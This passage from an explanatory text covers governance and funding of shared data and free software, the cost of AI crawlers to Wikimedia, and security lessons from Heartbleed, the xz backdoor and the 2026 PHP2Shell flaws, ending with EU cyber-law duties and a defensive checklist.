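Suppose forty hospitals, including the one in Porto, share the cost of retraining their pneumonia model. A hospital that left would keep the weights and the code but lose access to the other hospitals' scans, so it could not easily start again on its own. The hospitals should therefore agree on the rules before the first training run.

The hospitals first need to decide who votes. One vote per hospital is simple, but a hospital that supplies 20,000 scans may object to having no more influence than one that supplies 500. They could give each hospital one vote on medical questions, such as which errors to fix first, and divide the bill according to size. Debian's formula would set the quorum at 10 of the 40 hospitals. That seems low for adding a new source of patients' records, for which they might require two-thirds of all members.

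Every year, a small team drawn from several hospitals could check a sample of each member's scans against their labels. A hospital with too many errors would get a warning and a deadline to fix them. If it didn't fix them in time, it would lose its vote and, finally, its membership in the consortium. The rules also have to cover what happens to a hospital's records after it leaves. The other members could delete them at once, but removing the records' influence from the model would mean retraining it.

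An independent body such as a university or foundation should hold the name and the computing contract, so that the largest hospital can't take them over. The hospitals should also give patients a seat on the committee that approves new data and new uses. Patients supply the scans and bear the consequences of mistakes, but neither the four freedoms nor a vote among hospitals gives them a say.

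## Paying for upkeep and automated traffic

The forty hospitals can divide their bill because they know who belongs to the consortium. When anyone can copy a project, its maintainers don't know most of the users and can't bill them. Copies cost almost nothing, but somebody has to review patches, repair faults and run servers. If a manufacturer puts Ana's photo program in a million cameras, the GPL entitles the buyers to the source code but doesn't require the manufacturer to pay Ana.

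Every company that relies on Ana's program would lose if she stopped maintaining it, but each does best if another company pays her. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Ana is allowed to sell copies, but her first customer can give copies away, so she will probably earn more by selling support or new features.

### What companies save

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to measure what companies gain from free code. According to The Decoder's *Study*, one of their two datasets covers free code inside companies' products, and the other covers code that people use through company websites. The researchers used the size of each package to estimate how long programmers would need to rewrite it, then multiplied that time by programmers' wages.

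Rewriting every widely used package once would cost an estimated $4.15 billion. If each company had to write its own version of everything it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. Both estimates depend heavily on wages. At Indian rates they fall to $1.22 billion and $2.59 trillion, and at American rates they rise to $6.22 billion and $13.18 trillion.

Nobody would pay the trillions of dollars in the larger estimate, because if a free software library disappeared, a few companies would write replacements and sell them to the rest. The smaller estimate is closer to what society would spend, but it covers only writing the code, not the years of repairs that follow.

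The paper's finding about labour is more useful to funders. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), the researchers attribute 96% of the larger value to 5% of the developers, or nearly 3,000 people according to The Decoder. Paying 3,000 people $100,000 each for a year would cost $300 million, less than 0.01% of the $3.4 trillion the world spent on software in 2020.

### Who pays the maintainers

In 2024 Tidelift, a company that sold businesses support for free software and shared the income with maintainers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers. About 60% said they weren't paid for maintenance. Tidelift had a commercial interest in the problem, and the maintainers chose whether to answer. The survey also counted maintainers of tiny libraries and of widely used software equally, so it doesn't show how many of the 3,000 most important developers work unpaid. Many people who work on Linux, for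 instance, are paid by their employers to do so.

But even essential projects can be underfunded. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) recall in *Mining the commons* that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was relying on about $2,000 a year in donations when a serious flaw was discovered in 2014. Emergency money followed, but only in short bursts.

Governments can pay more steadily. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, hires developers to do agreed work on widely used free software. By early 2025 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects, including €1 million for GNOME, a desktop for free operating systems. Each project releases the results under its free licence, so companies that contribute nothing benefit too. Public funding allows this free riding, as it does with street lighting, and leaves all four freedoms intact.

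Government funding suits dull jobs, such as writing tests, that no single company wants to finance. But officials choose the projects, and a new government can cut the budget. When a contract ends, a project may also be left with more code and nobody paid to maintain it.

### What crawlers cost Wikipedia

Users of a program can run their copies for years without contacting the project that made it, but people who want current facts from an open information system keep returning to its servers, and they increasingly use automated tools to do so. AI developers collect training data with crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically, and AI services fetch pages while a user waits for an answer.

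Crawlers cost more per page than human readers do. Wikimedia keeps recently requested pages in caches on servers close to its readers. Most people want the same popular articles, so Wikimedia can usually serve their requests from a cache. Crawlers also request articles that nobody has opened for months, which have to come from a distant core data centre. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests. On those figures, a bot's page view causes about 3.4 times as many of these requests as a person's.

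The three Wikimedia employees also found that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models. This growth left less room for surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour.

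Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, still attribute 35% of page views to bots. They write both that this traffic has lessened and that it continues to grow, but their numbers mostly support the first claim. Page views by bots that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. The bots' share has stayed high partly because people visit less. Human page views fell by 8% in 2025 and by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. In May 2026 they reached 12.4 billion, the lowest monthly figure since the count began in 2015.

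Programs also download images and query databases, which page views don't count. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that Wikimedia thinks the agents may have caused a partial outage of the service that runs queries on Wikidata.

Wikimedia cannot always tell human visitors from bots. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that new methods of analysis revealed that some supposed human visitors were bots built to evade detection. The newspaper feature *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) attributes nearly a third of the most intensive demand to scraping, which conflicts with the engineers' figure of at least 65%. I would trust the engineers' figure, although they measured it in early 2025.

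The Wikimedia Foundation spent only $3.1 million on internet hosting in the year to June 2024, compared with $106.8 million on salaries and benefits. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller, reports about 25 billion page views a month, so hosting cost roughly $10 per million views. Wikimedia could afford to pay several times that. Crawlers do more damage by taking up engineers' time than by adding to the hosting bill. Session notes on Wikimedia Phabricator, titled *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, describe a large impact even though Wikimedia employs about 40 engineers to keep the sites running.

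Losing readers may do even more harm, because some readers become editors or donors. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Even if the estimate is right, the summaries account for only part of the fall in visits.

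Small sites lack the reserves to absorb heavy automated traffic. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (2025) describes a modest database that received 700 to 900 requests a minute, or at least a million a day. Only 15% came from bots that identified themselves as bots. The operator reduced the server's load by putting it behind Cloudflare, which filters website traffic.

### Charging for a faster service

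In December 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales complained that a nonprofit has to bear the cost surges caused by AI training (The Signpost, 2025). Wikimedia could already charge for heavy use through its subsidiary Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells companies fast, reliable access to data that everyone may copy free of charge. It lists prices from one cent per request, $5 per gigabyte for daily copies of whole projects, and $100,000 a year for a live stream of changes. Customers pay for delivery and support, sign no extra licence for the data, and may keep it indefinitely.

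Like Stallman's sale of Emacs tapes, paid API access does not restrict the free software freedoms as long as people who don't pay can still get the same material. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enhanced Free API Accounts*, a free account includes 5,000 requests a month and new copies of whole projects twice a month.

In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise took in $8.3 million, more than double the previous year's revenue, and spent $4.4 million. It had 13 commercial customers, including some that were on trial periods or paid in kind. The profit of almost $3.9 million was larger than Wikimedia's hosting bill a year earlier, but the service supplied only 4% of the Foundation's revenue. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. It did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with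 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*.

Khattar and Kostakis fear that such deals could turn into enclosure, the fencing off of a shared resource for private gain. They don't object to charging AI companies, but they do object to secret terms, negotiations without community oversight, and reliance on a few large customers, since a customer that pays much of the budget can threaten to leave. They propose a levy on heavy commercial use, a limit on how much any one client or industry may contribute, and more public and charitable funding.

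The Foundation limits income from the service to 30% of its revenue, which partly answers this criticism. But the limit applies to all customers together, so a single company could still supply most of that income. The levy could charge companies for fetching pages from Wikimedia's servers without violating the freedoms, but a licence fee for using copies they already have would violate them.

Before the paid service existed, Wikimedia depended on companies' goodwill. Tarkowski and Valdelli note that Google gave it more than $10 million over the years, but without an agreement Wikimedia could enforce. A contract gives the Foundation a firmer claim to payment, but only from companies that find paying easier than scraping.

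### Rate limits and the right to fork

In March 2026 Wikimedia began to make scraping harder by limiting requests to its APIs, the channels through which programs request data. About a third of API requests came from clients that didn't identify themselves, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Under the limits in MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*, such a client can make 500 requests an hour, and a program that logs in can make 10,000. Bots that a wiki's community has approved have much higher limits.

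With a limit of 500 requests an hour and one article per request, copying all 65 million Wikipedia articles would take almost 15 years, or about nine months for someone logged in. Anyone can instead download one of Wikimedia's free bulk copies, so the limits barely affect the freedom to copy text.

Commenting on the article by Mueller and colleagues, HaeB, a Signpost team member, pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk copy of its media files for over a decade. Crawlers therefore couldn't use the "good citizen" method of downloading a bulk copy for the files they wanted most. HaeB warned that if Wikimedia also restricted page-by-page downloads, it would in effect abandon the right to fork.

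At the time, Wikimedia asked people who downloaded media to stay below 25 megabits a second. If its 144 million files average four megabytes each, copying them all at that speed would take one person almost six years. A Wikimedia product manager replied that the Foundation was considering bulk copies and had never intended to block all image downloads. Müller added that companies scrape even material Wikimedia already offers in bulk, because they want one tool that works on every website. Forks therefore need bulk copies, but offering them won't stop careless crawlers.

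Limits also take up volunteers' time. On Wikitech-l (2026), Wikimedia's mailing list for developers, a contributor worried that people would not do a small analysis if they needed a long discussion to get permission for it. The Foundation replied that the ordinary allowance should be enough in most cases and that it could grant exemptions. Another volunteer wrote on the list that he felt more constrained with each change.

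Blocking is a stronger measure and more prone to error. Petrillo and Müller note that anyone can pretend to be a particular bot, so measures against one crawler can affect everyone who reuses the data. An aggressive filter may also block software used by blind readers or archives. Blocking doesn't revoke the freedoms that come with a copy, but people who can't obtain a copy can't exercise them.

### Telling crawlers what they may do

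For decades, websites have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. A site can name particular crawlers in the file, but it has no standard way to accept one use of a page and refuse another. The AI Preferences working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is proposing one. A newspaper could then welcome search engines but ask AI developers not to train on its articles, in a form that any crawler can read.

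Creative Commons proposed a related scheme, CC signals, in June 2025. The keeper of a collection uses a signal to state what they want in return when machines use the collection. Every signal includes a request for credit. The keeper can also ask for support for the collection, for a contribution to shared knowledge more broadly, or for the AI system to be open.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes much of the IETF's work. In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, Noble (2026) warns that these preferences could become legally binding in some countries and let website owners veto lawful research. She is more worried about a second group, Web Bot Auth, which is designing a cryptographic way for bots to prove their identity. She accepts that the group's work could help against overly aggressive bots. But sites could also admit only bots on an approved list and charge for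 a place on it, which would shut out archivists, researchers and start-ups that can't pay.

Publishers reply that the web was open because both sides gained. Search engines copied their pages and sent back readers, whose visits paid for the writing. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite Cloudflare figures that support the publishers' complaint that they now get less in return. Google fetched two pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020 and 18 by mid-2025. If the income disappears, publishers will write less or put more behind paywalls. Publishers also argue that a precise signal can keep pages open to search engines when they would otherwise block every crawler.

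That last argument works well for a newspaper, which never gave readers the four freedoms. A free encyclopedia has already licensed its text for any purpose, so a binding ban on training would contradict its licence. It can still ask for credit or support, as long as it makes clear that this is a request. Signals also do little about server costs, because the worst crawlers already ignore robots.txt. Proof of identity might help more. With it, a site could let a known archive make many requests free of charge, while still allowing unidentified visitors a modest number.

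### A budget for doubled traffic

Suppose volunteers run an encyclopedia of regional history that people view 10 million times a month, and donations cover the $1,000 monthly hosting bill. Then crawlers double the traffic by adding another 10 million views a month. If hosting costs are proportional to the number of expensive requests, and a crawler's view causes 3.4 times as many of them as a person's, the crawlers add $3,400 a month, which brings the bill to $4,400.

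The table compares the remedies, with staff time at $50 an hour. The shortfall is the costs left after the usual $1,000 in donations and any new income. The prices and success rates are illustrative, except for the 30% rate, which is roughly the share of abusive requests that Wikimedia stopped in mid-2026, according to the newspaper feature.

| Remedy | Assumption | Monthly cost | New income | Shortfall |
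| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The site serves every request | $4,400 | $0 | $3,400 |
| Donations | 340 more people give $10 a month | $4,400 | $3,400 | $0 |
| Public grant | It covers the crawlers' cost; reports take 5 hours | $4,650 | $3,400 | $250 |
| Paid access | Companies behind half the crawling switch to a paid feed, which costs $600 to run and earns $1,000 | $3,300 | $1,000 | $1,300 |
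| Rate limits | They stop 30% of the crawling and take 10 hours to manage | $3,880 | $0 | $2,880 |
| Blocking | A $200 service stops 90% of the crawling; correcting its mistakes takes 4 hours | $1,740 | $0 | $740 |

Donations rank first only because the table assumes 340 new donors. Crawlers don't donate, and if AI services answer readers' questions, fewer people will see the request for donations. A grant works well while it lasts, but it means using public money to serve other people's crawlers.

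Blocking is the cheapest remedy the site can apply on its own, but it can also shut out human readers. If the filter wrongly stops 1% of human page views, 100,000 of them fail every month. Rate limits are gentler, and their savings depend mainly on how many crawlers they catch. If they caught 80% of crawlers instead of 30%, the monthly cost would fall to $2,180.

Paid access has the most room to grow. Each page a crawler requests costs this site about $0.00034, while Wikimedia's paid service starts at a cent per request. At that price, selling 3.4% of the crawled pages would cover the added cost of crawler traffic. But few companies will pay for pages they can scrape for free, so the site needs effective limits on scraping before it can sell much access.

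The site should also publish a complete copy of the encyclopedia every month, including the pictures, and let universities or archives host it. Anyone could then fork the whole encyclopedia, even if the site strictly limited page-by-page crawling.

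## Keeping shared infrastructure secure

The volunteers who run that regional encyclopedia would probably use MediaWiki, the program behind Wikipedia. MediaWiki depends on the programming language PHP, and the server would need something like OpenSSL to encrypt its traffic. Hundreds of strangers wrote this software. All of it is free, so anyone may search the code for flaws. Supporters have long argued that this makes free software safer than proprietary software. Eric Raymond, who co-founded the OSI, summarized the argument in 1997 as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

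### Who reads the code

Freedom 1 lets anyone inspect a program, but nobody has to. Most people who install a free library assume that an expert has already checked it, and experts may assume that another expert has. Reading code for security flaws is slow and takes skill.

Attackers may read the code too. Vendors of proprietary software have used this as an argument for secrecy, but a good attacker can also find flaws in an executable. Volker Dusch, an engineer who worked on PHP's security in 2026, warned that people can now turn a patch, or even an executable, into an attack much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Secrecy therefore protects software less than it used to, though source code is still easier to search for flaws than an executable.

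Studies that compare open and closed software show no large advantage for either. Coverity, which sells a tool for scanning code, found 0.59 defects per 1,000 lines in the open source code it scanned in 2013 and 0.72 in proprietary code. These figures cover only mistakes that the tool could recognize. Guido Schryen's *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011) compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used programs and concluded that how well developers repaired flaws depended mainly on their policies, not on whether they published the source code.

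Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Raymond's idea on a version of the Linux kernel in 2009. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files that fewer people had changed. The busiest files were probably also the most complicated, and someone who edits a file isn't necessarily checking it. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that having many contributors makes code safe.

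The four freedoms help more reliably once somebody has found a flaw. Anyone may repair an old version of a free program and share the result, whereas customers can't repair an old version of a proprietary program that its vendor has abandoned. When PHP needed urgent fixes in October 2026, its security team helped others adapt them for versions the project no longer supported.

### Heartbleed

At the end of 2011, when OpenSSL had been public for 13 years, a contributor submitted a feature that was missing a check. The one developer who reviewed it also overlooked the mistake, and the feature was released the following March. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

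Nobody reported the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL for two years, until a Google researcher and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found it in spring 2014. By then about half a million websites were vulnerable. Operators had to replace their keys as well as the software, and the social insurance numbers of about 900 people were stolen from Canada's tax agency before it could shut down its online services.

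At the time, OpenSSL had only one full-time developer. Millions of people had the right to inspect the code, but very few did. That right eventually helped expose Heartbleed, because Google's researcher could read the code without asking permission, but two years is a long time for a flaw to remain in software that protects payments. Emergency funding after Heartbleed let OpenSSL employ more people.

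### The xz backdoor

More maintainers would have helped OpenSSL, but an attacker can also volunteer to become a maintainer. Most Linux systems include xz, a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it almost alone for years when, in late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The next year, several accounts that probably belonged to the same operation complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish releases.

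In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that would have given its owner control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March, after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and some other systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

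Access to the source helped Freund trace the delay to xz within days. But nobody had found the backdoor by routine reading, which Jia Tan had made harder by including an essential part of it only in the release archive, the package of source files that distributors download. That part was missing from the public repository, so people who read the repository were reading different code from what Debian compiled.

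Reproducible builds let people check that a published executable matches its source code. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. Ordinary builds often differ because they include the date or a folder name. Once developers remove such differences, several people can compile the program independently and compare their results with the published executable.

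This check alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because independent builders who started from the same archive would all have produced the same infected program. They would have seen a difference only if some of them had started from the public repository or somebody had compared it with the archive.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether "Black October" was a real emergency or an overreaction by the security industry. That month, the PHP project fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let outsiders run their own code on a web server. By common estimates, about 70% of websites use PHP. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in PHP's public code for more than a decade.

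PHP's developers already knew about one of the flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that a core developer noticed it in 2024 while fixing another problem from an external audit. The audit received public money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency (The PHP Foundation, 2026). Nobody could show how to exploit the flaw, and every repair had a drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another might have made servers easier to overload, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The small security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed this process and a lack of resources.

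In 2026 PHP joined Patch the Planet, a programme through which OpenAI gives free software projects access to cybersecurity models that it otherwise restricts (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The security firm Calif audited PHP as part of the programme and reported the flaws on 11 August, with a working attack. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Since four organizations found them in one year, an attacker with a similar model might soon have found them too.

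The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from a Linux distribution or a hosting company, which needs time to prepare its own packages. The developers therefore sent these distributors the fix in confidence, under an embargo, and planned to release it on 22 October. The secret came out in stages:

- On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible had not known about the restrictions. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day.
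- At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.
- On 21 October, Chainguard, one of the companies that had received the fix early, published it more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified protecting its customers early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't hold up. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, but an attempted attack doesn't necessarily work. The Foundation had checked several supposed attacks circulating the evening before and found none that worked. Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, he could have pressed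 for an earlier release to everyone. Chainguard's decision protected its own customers but increased the risk to other PHP users.

Governments in Europe and elsewhere took websites offline that day (The Straits Times, 2026, *Government websites go dark*). The British government ordered dozens of official sites shut down (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Wikimedia switched off supporting services until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

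The mass break-ins that people feared had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports more than 50,000 attempts, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, against one laboratory's decoy servers and sensors. A separate researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. No victim was publicly known, and one security company withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

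This doesn't show that the shutdowns were an overreaction. Trail of Bits said it had an unpublished attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, so the danger was real. The shutdowns and quick patches may also partly explain why so little happened. For most public websites, a day offline does much less harm than a break-in.

A free software licence lets people repair a program but doesn't make anyone install the repair, and many servers will stay vulnerable for years. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which (about 15%) used versions that the project no longer supports. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

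Heartbleed lasted because hardly anyone was checking the code for flaws. In PHP's case, an audit led a developer to one of the flaws, but the project then lacked the people and the procedure to act on it. Three developers whom the Foundation pays full time did most of the repairs in 2026, and they had to find every place in the code with the same mistake. AI will probably make it more common for flaws to be found but not fixed, since it can search code faster than a small team can agree on repairs.

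### Who is answerable for a flaw

Free licences disclaim all warranty, as far as the law allows. If a flaw in Ana's photo program exposes a stranger's pictures, he usually has no claim against her. That is reasonable, because she gave the program away and may not know he uses it.

The disclaimer protects Ana, but it does not remove other people's obligations. A manufacturer that puts her program in a camera still has duties to its customers under their contracts and consumer law. A hospital is still responsible for keeping its patients' records safe, whatever software it chose. An organization that wants someone to be answerable for a free program can pay a company to support it under a contract that sets deadlines for repairs.

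The EU's revised law on defective products also explicitly includes software, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person who suffers certain kinds of harm can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, even if the defect was in a free software component. The law exempts free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the camera's manufacturer, not Ana, would have to pay.

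### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that apply before anybody suffers harm. The EU adopted it in October 2024 for "products with digital elements", which range from baby monitors to apps. The law firm BCLP points out that the Act's definition of software is broad enough to include free software, so whether a free software project must comply depends largely on the exemptions.

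The European Commission's first draft, in 2022, exempted free software outside commercial activity, but suggested that charging for technical support could make a project commercial. The Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language, feared that it could become liable for companies' products because they contained code it had given away. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, the OSI and other organizations warned in an open letter that the law could discourage free software development in Europe. The FSFE wanted the duties to fall on companies that earn money from the software.

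The groups won most of what they asked for. The final Act does not apply to people who only contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Hosting free programs in a public repository doesn't count as selling them, and the way a project pays for its development doesn't by itself make it commercial. A non-profit may even charge for its software if it spends everything it earns, after costs, on its non-profit aims.

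The Act also created a category, the open-source steward, for organizations that are not manufacturers but give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Many software foundations fit this description. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, and authorities can't fine them for breaking the Act's rules.

| | Already applies in December 2026 | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
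| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer who publishes free software without commercial activity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Open-source steward | Probably nothing yet | Write and follow a security policy; cooperate with authorities; report exploited flaws and severe incidents, as far as it is involved in development |
| Manufacturer | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Also design products securely; keep a list of their components; check those from others, including free ones; provide free security updates, normally for at least five years |

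The steward's entry for 2026 is uncertain. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives 11 September 2026 as the date when manufacturers must start reporting, but it gives no date for stewards, who must also report. The article that sets out stewards' duties applies only from December 2027, so they probably don't have to report before then. A foundation would still be wise to decide now who would file a report.

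Suppose the camera manufacturer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its cameras. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 12 March, the final report is due by 26 March. For a severe incident, such as a break-in that lets criminals tamper with the cameras' updates, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. Reports go through a single website to the national response team and ENISA.

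Security experts objected to this during the negotiations because many officials would learn about unrepaired flaws. The early leaks about PHP show why they were worried. The Act partly addresses the objection by letting national teams delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, but the manufacturer still has to file it within 24 hours.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component must tell the people who maintain it and share any fix it has written. Even the GPL doesn't require either step. A maintainer like Ana could therefore receive security fixes from companies that would not otherwise have shared them.

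It is still hard to tell a hobby project from a business. Sorena, a compliance website, relied on the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 to say that donations can count as payment if only donors receive releases or updates. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July, with a section on free software (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). A project that gives donors early security fixes should read that section or release the fixes to everyone at the same time.

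### A checklist for projects and the people who depend on them

The following measures suit both software projects and the organizations that rely on them, such as a city that runs its own copy of a map server.

- Know the dependencies. Keep a list of every component and its version, including the components inside other components, and check that each still receives security fixes. After Heartbleed and again in October 2026, organizations without such a list had to search their systems before they could start patching.
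- Have more than one maintainer. This addresses Heartbleed, where a single reviewer missed the mistake, and it makes a tired volunteer like Collin harder to pressure. To avoid another Jia Tan, require two people to approve each release, and give newcomers authority over small parts first. A city can't appoint a project's maintainers, but it can pay an engineer to help review changes.
- Make builds reproducible, and start them from the public repository. This addresses the xz backdoor, which depended on a difference between the repository and the release archive. The city can ask its supplier whether anyone independent has repeated the build.
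- Provide a private channel for reports. Publish an address that at least two people read, and say how soon they will answer. This addresses the danger that PHP faced in August 2026, when a report in the public bug tracker would have shown attackers where to look.
- Agree on a disclosure time. Give the fix to as few people as possible, get their written agreement to the date, and decide in advance who may bring it forward after a leak. This addresses the broken embargo. PHP planned to publish 72 days after Calif's report, which was not excessive for a fix that so many distributors had to package. The city should keep someone available on release day and know which services it can switch off.

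PHP's earlier delay needs another remedy, because the security team knew about one flaw in 2024 but couldn't choose a repair. A project should name one person who must choose the repair if the team hasn't agreed on one within, say, 60 days. An imperfect repair in 2024 would have annoyed some extension authors, but it would have given them almost two years to adapt before Calif showed how to exploit the flaw.
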